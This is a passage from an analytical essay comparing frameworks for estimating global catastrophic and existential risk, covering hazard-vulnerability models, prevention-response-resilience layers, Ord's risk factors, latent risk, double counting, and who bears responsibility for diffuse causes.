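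Nuclear weapons are Liu and colleagues' clearest example of an intended vulnerability. Some countries keep missiles ready to launch on a warning of attack, although warning systems make mistakes. Liu and colleagues cite the economist Kenneth Boulding, who observed that weapons with no chance of going off would deter nobody. Governments also accept exposure for reasons unrelated to survival. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions of dollars rebuilding New Orleans, knowing the city would remain unsafe.

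A "boring apocalypse" is a collapse without a spectacular hazard as its cause. A society might exhaust its forests and fisheries, neglect its infrastructure and lose trust in its officials over several decades, until an ordinary drought causes it to collapse. Liu and colleagues warn that preventing nuclear war or defeating a pandemic would achieve little if social strife or ecosystem collapse ruined humanity a few decades later.

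They describe past collapses as slow, but also quote writers who think that civilisations often fall suddenly. Both can be true if a long decline leads to a sudden fall, as in the "long fuse big bang" of Homer-Dixon and his colleagues.

A more serious difficulty with the formula is that its hazard term doesn't distinguish dangerous years from safe ones. Liu and colleagues accept that something must set off a collapse, but allow that it could be a minor event, or many minor events that nobody notices. Some minor event is almost certain to happen in any year. Differences in risk must then come from vulnerability and exposure, and Liu and colleagues offer no scale for measuring either. An analyst can conclude from the multiplication only that the risk disappears if any of the three factors is zero.

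The categories are also hard to apply consistently. Uniform crops count as an infrastructure vulnerability and also, through people's diets, as a cultural one. Shared systems such as the internet and energy markets count as exposures, while centralised power grids count as vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach makes responses more complicated to design. They add that attempts to reduce one vulnerability may create another.

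### Three layers of defence

It is easier to attach probabilities to stages of a disaster than to vulnerability in general. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, ask how a threat gets past each of three defences. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to recover. For any one threat,

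p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. Their product, p, is the probability of extinction from that threat. The multiplication is exact because g is conditional on prevention having failed, and e is conditional on both prevention and response having failed.

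Suppose c is 2 percent, g is 50 percent and e is 1 percent. The probability of extinction is then 1 in 10,000. Lowering c by half a percentage point would cut that risk by a quarter. The same reduction in g would cut it by only 1 percent, and in e by half. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which of the three probabilities their money could cut by the largest proportion. The easiest improvements to each layer eventually run out, so a large budget should usually cover all three.

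An asteroid is an exception because a large impact affects the whole world almost at once, so g is close to 100 percent and spending on response would achieve little. It is better to invest in prevention, by finding and deflecting asteroids, and in resilience, by securing food. An epidemic leaves more time for response because it grows in many small steps, but if cases double every week, a four-week delay means sixteen times as many to deal with.

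The same hazard can also get through the defences in different ways. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare two nuclear wars. One starts with a false alarm, and smoke from the burning cities causes a nuclear winter that nobody survives. The other escalates from a conventional war and leaves survivors, but they never rebuild, and they die in a later disaster that an advanced society could have avoided. Better warning systems would help prevent the false alarm, and diplomacy would help prevent the escalation. Food that can be produced with little sunlight would help most in the nuclear winter, while the survivors of the other war would need tools and knowledge. A single estimate for "nuclear war" would hide these differences.

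Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that they did not consider how the layers affect one another. For example, travel restrictions in a pandemic might strengthen response by slowing the spread but weaken resilience by delaying research on a treatment. Their formula also covers only one threat at a time. Applying it to ten hazards in isolation and adding the results would give the usual sum, with the same errors.

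They do discuss events that weaken the defences against other threats. In 1977, two aircraft collided on a runway in Tenerife, in the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes there, and the congestion prevented pilots from using a separate taxi route to the runway. The attack did not directly harm anyone on the two planes, but it removed a safeguard.

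Suppose a regional war weakened all three layers, raising c, g and e by half each. The probability of extinction would more than triple, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,000, but someone who looked at only one layer would see a 50 percent increase. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that dividing money between the layers may be less important than dealing with conditions that weaken all of them.

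### Risk factors

Toby Ord calls such a condition an existential risk factor. In *The Precipice* he measures its contribution as

P(X | f = f_now) − P(X | f = f_min)

X is an existential catastrophe, and f is the level of the factor, such as the chance of a war between great powers. The first term is the risk at the factor's present level, and the second is the risk if the factor were as low as possible. The difference is how much the risk would fall if the factor were reduced to that minimum.

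Ord guessed that about a tenth of his total risk of one in six would disappear if great powers were certain not to fight this century. That is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times his estimate of the risk from nuclear war. A great-power war could speed up the development of dangerous weapons and make governments less willing to cooperate against pandemics. It would also worsen a famine caused by an eruption darkening the sky, because hostile governments would be less likely to share food.

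The measure puts risk factors and hazards in the same units, so a planner can compare them. But the 1.7 points are already part of the figures for AI, engineered pandemics and other hazards in Ord's table, so adding them as an extra row would count them twice. The contributions of different factors also overlap. For instance, strong international institutions might reduce the risk by 1.5 points, largely by preventing the same wars.

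*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a forum post, objects that hazards and risk factors hardly differ. If Y makes X more likely, so that P(X | Y) is greater than P(X), then P(Y | X) is also greater than P(Y). So if great-power war is a risk factor for existential catastrophe, existential catastrophe is also a risk factor for great-power war. One thing can also be both a hazard and a risk factor. Climate change, for example, might make the Earth unable to support complex societies, and it might also worsen other dangers.

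Ord's formula is mathematically correct, but it describes association, and a planner needs to know about causes. Suppose people buy more tinned food in years when war is likely. Purchases of tinned food would then predict catastrophe, but banning them would not prevent it. The formula is useful only if its second term gives the risk after somebody has actually reduced the factor. In a later review of climate risk, Ord makes a similar distinction between cuts in expected emissions, which lowered the risk, and evidence that the climate is less sensitive than scientists had feared, which showed that the risk had always been lower.

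The same review puts the chance of a nuclear war starting higher than it seemed when he wrote the book. A factor's contribution depends on its current level, so an estimate from 2020 may already be out of date.

The overlap between hazards and factors is less of a problem. Climate change can appear in both groups as long as nobody adds the two figures together. Its figure as a hazard measures how often it directly causes a catastrophe, while its figure as a factor measures how much the total risk would fall without it.

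Another forum post, *A critique of The Precipice*, praises Ord's treatment of risk factors but criticises him for offering several ways to judge a risk's importance without a rule for combining them. One person might prioritise AI because its probability is highest, and another nuclear war because it could happen sooner and would weaken humanity against other threats. The four critics see no way to settle this that would stop people from favouring whichever approach supports their existing beliefs.

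Ord's formula settles part of the disagreement, since it could express nuclear war's indirect effects as a probability, but it does not settle how much weight to give to dangers that could come soon. The critics also distrust the probabilities and would first invest in resilience, including the systems that supply food, water and medicine to survivors. They admit that this approach has a brutal side, because it treats the deaths of part of the population as an acceptable loss, so they recommend it alongside efforts to reduce particular risks.

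### Latent risk

Resilience after a disaster also depends on choices people make long before it. Arnscheidt and colleagues include this in their framework, which adds latent risk to hazards, vulnerability and amplification. Latent risk is a danger that stays dormant until conditions change.

In their example of a programme that sprays particles to cool the planet, the latent danger is the rapid warming that would follow an interruption. A 0.5 percent chance of interruption each year would add up to about 5 percent over ten years and 22 percent over fifty. The damage from an interruption could also grow, because continued emissions would increase the warming the particles were holding back. Someone who assessed the programme in its early years would therefore see the danger at its smallest.

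In a volcanic eruption, the hazard is the eruption itself, vulnerability includes dependence on a few crops, and amplification could include export bans that make food shortages worse. Arnscheidt and colleagues add that important infrastructure is clustered near some volcanoes, so even a moderate eruption could do damage far away. They also mention work that applies the idea of amplification to AI, which could destabilise societies and economies well before any system matched general human abilities.

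Latent risk matters most if the famine leads to collapse. Earlier generations would already have burned most of the easily accessible coal, oil and gas, so the survivors might be unable to industrialise again. They might also have lost the simpler techniques that modern technology replaced. But they could take metal from ruined cities instead of mining it. None of this affects anyone's life today, so an assessment that counts only the people an eruption would kill leaves it out.

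Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "latent risk" differently, to mean harm that many people cause without knowing it. Their example is asbestos, which builders used widely before anyone realised it damaged health. The danger of interrupted spraying is latent only in Arnscheidt's sense, because scientists already know about it.

Arnscheidt and colleagues concede that analysts could describe latent risk in terms of hazards and vulnerabilities that change over time. They keep it separate because it draws attention to how present choices affect dangers in futures that may not happen. They also say their framework is not a complete causal model, and suggest that research on polycrisis may be better suited to studying hazards that trigger one another.

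### Overlap and dependence

| Way of dividing the risk | What an analyst would look at after a huge eruption | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system, spread, failure to prevent | Food supply, particles in the air, lack of alternative foods | One event can damage many systems |
| Hazard, vulnerability, exposure | The eruption, reliance on a few crops, life on a single planet | No scale for vulnerability or exposure |
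| Prevention, response, resilience | Whether anyone could stop it, contain the damage or survive it | Effects of one layer on another |
| Risk factors | Hostility between governments that would have to share food | Contributions overlap |
| Hazard, amplification, vulnerability, latent risk | The eruption, export bans, reliance on a few crops, depleted fuels | Hazards that trigger one another |

These schemes all divide a whole into parts, so they face some of the same objections as lists of hazards. The list of critical systems is more prone to double counting than those lists are. An eruption could damage crops, transport, electricity and health care, so an analyst who added up the risk for each system would count the same catastrophe four times. Avin and colleagues tried to keep the overlap between systems small but acknowledge that some remains. Ocean acidity, for example, is closely tied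 to the water, carbon and sulphur cycles.

Avin and colleagues use their categories mainly to find shared weaknesses and the experts who understand them, so overlap between categories is acceptable for their purpose. Overlap becomes a problem when estimating the total risk, because adding up the categories would count some catastrophes more than once. To avoid this, an analyst would have to assign each catastrophe to one system, such as the one that failed first, and the order of failure could be hard to establish.

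A different problem arises when the factors depend on one another, because a measure aimed at one may change another. If leaders came to believe that low-light food made nuclear war survivable, they might take greater risks. In the invented example, the programme halves the deaths from starvation, so it would do more harm than good in the nuclear case only if it more than doubled the chance of war. If the bombs also killed 300 million people directly, raising the chance of war by a little over 60 percent would be enough. Such a large effect seems unlikely, but analysts who multiplied fixed probabilities would miss it. As with Simon's near-decomposability, they can treat the factors separately only if the factors influence one another weakly.

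### Missing numbers

Few of these frameworks have produced estimates. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a formula but no values for a real threat, and the papers by Liu et al. and Avin et al. give categories. Ord's figure for great-power war is a guess. A planner can use the frameworks to come up with options such as producing food in low light, but needs probabilities and costs to decide whether to pay for them.

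Arnscheidt and colleagues reply that precision may be out of reach, because nobody can know the full state of the global system and experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes or how likely they are. They recommend better ways of collecting expert judgement and institutions that can adapt quickly. Their reply is fair to someone who demands exact figures, but the same difficulty affects every method, including theirs, so it is no reason to prefer one over another. The four critics of *The Precipice* could not agree on whether unreliable numbers are better than none.

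The defence layers seem to offer the best chance of better estimates, because small threats test them regularly. Health agencies know how many outbreaks they have contained and how many have spread to other countries, so they could estimate something like g for ordinary diseases. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, makes the related argument that a civilisation that deals well with pandemics, wars and environmental damage will have more of the resources, foresight and ability to cooperate needed against a threat of extinction.

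That is plausible for general abilities such as cooperation. It is less convincing for specialised ones, since a country can become very good at quarantine without learning anything about feeding people when sunlight is blocked. Records of small threats also provide little evidence about e, the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, because no such catastrophe has tested humanity's resilience in modern times.

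### Responsibility for diffuse causes

Lists of hazards have the practical advantage that governments can assign each item to somebody. When a danger emerges from trade, farming methods and the habits of millions of firms, nobody is clearly responsible for it. Arnscheidt and colleagues recognise the lack of "identifiable risk owners" as an obstacle, and admit that a focus on systems can obscure the role of individual people and organisations.

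They also show that responsibility can be more concentrated than the word "system" suggests. Seventy-eight companies and states that produce fossil fuels account for more than 70 percent of all the carbon dioxide that people have emitted, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. The sources of vulnerability are often harder to trace. A company that keeps few spare parts and buys from the cheapest supplier can charge less than a more cautious competitor, so the company and its customers make choices that are reasonable for each of them but leave the whole economy more fragile.

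The legal categories that Liu and colleagues use could help assign responsibility in such cases. But the law treats a failure to act as an omission only if somebody had a duty to act, and no government clearly has a duty to protect the world from volcanoes. The threat of punishment can also encourage organisations to hide dangers, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out, so it works only if the authorities can enforce it.

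Arnscheidt and colleagues propose central risk offices that would monitor the causes of global catastrophe and take responsibility for planning. They accept that any body set up to govern a complex system becomes part of it and might make matters worse. Producing food in low light is the kind of project that needs a central office. Defence ministries deal with nuclear war, space agencies look for asteroids and geological surveys watch volcanoes, but none of them produces food. Agriculture ministries work on food, but voters judge them on ordinary harvests. A central office could take on the project if it had its own budget and did not have to persuade each ministry to pay for preparations the other ministries could make instead.
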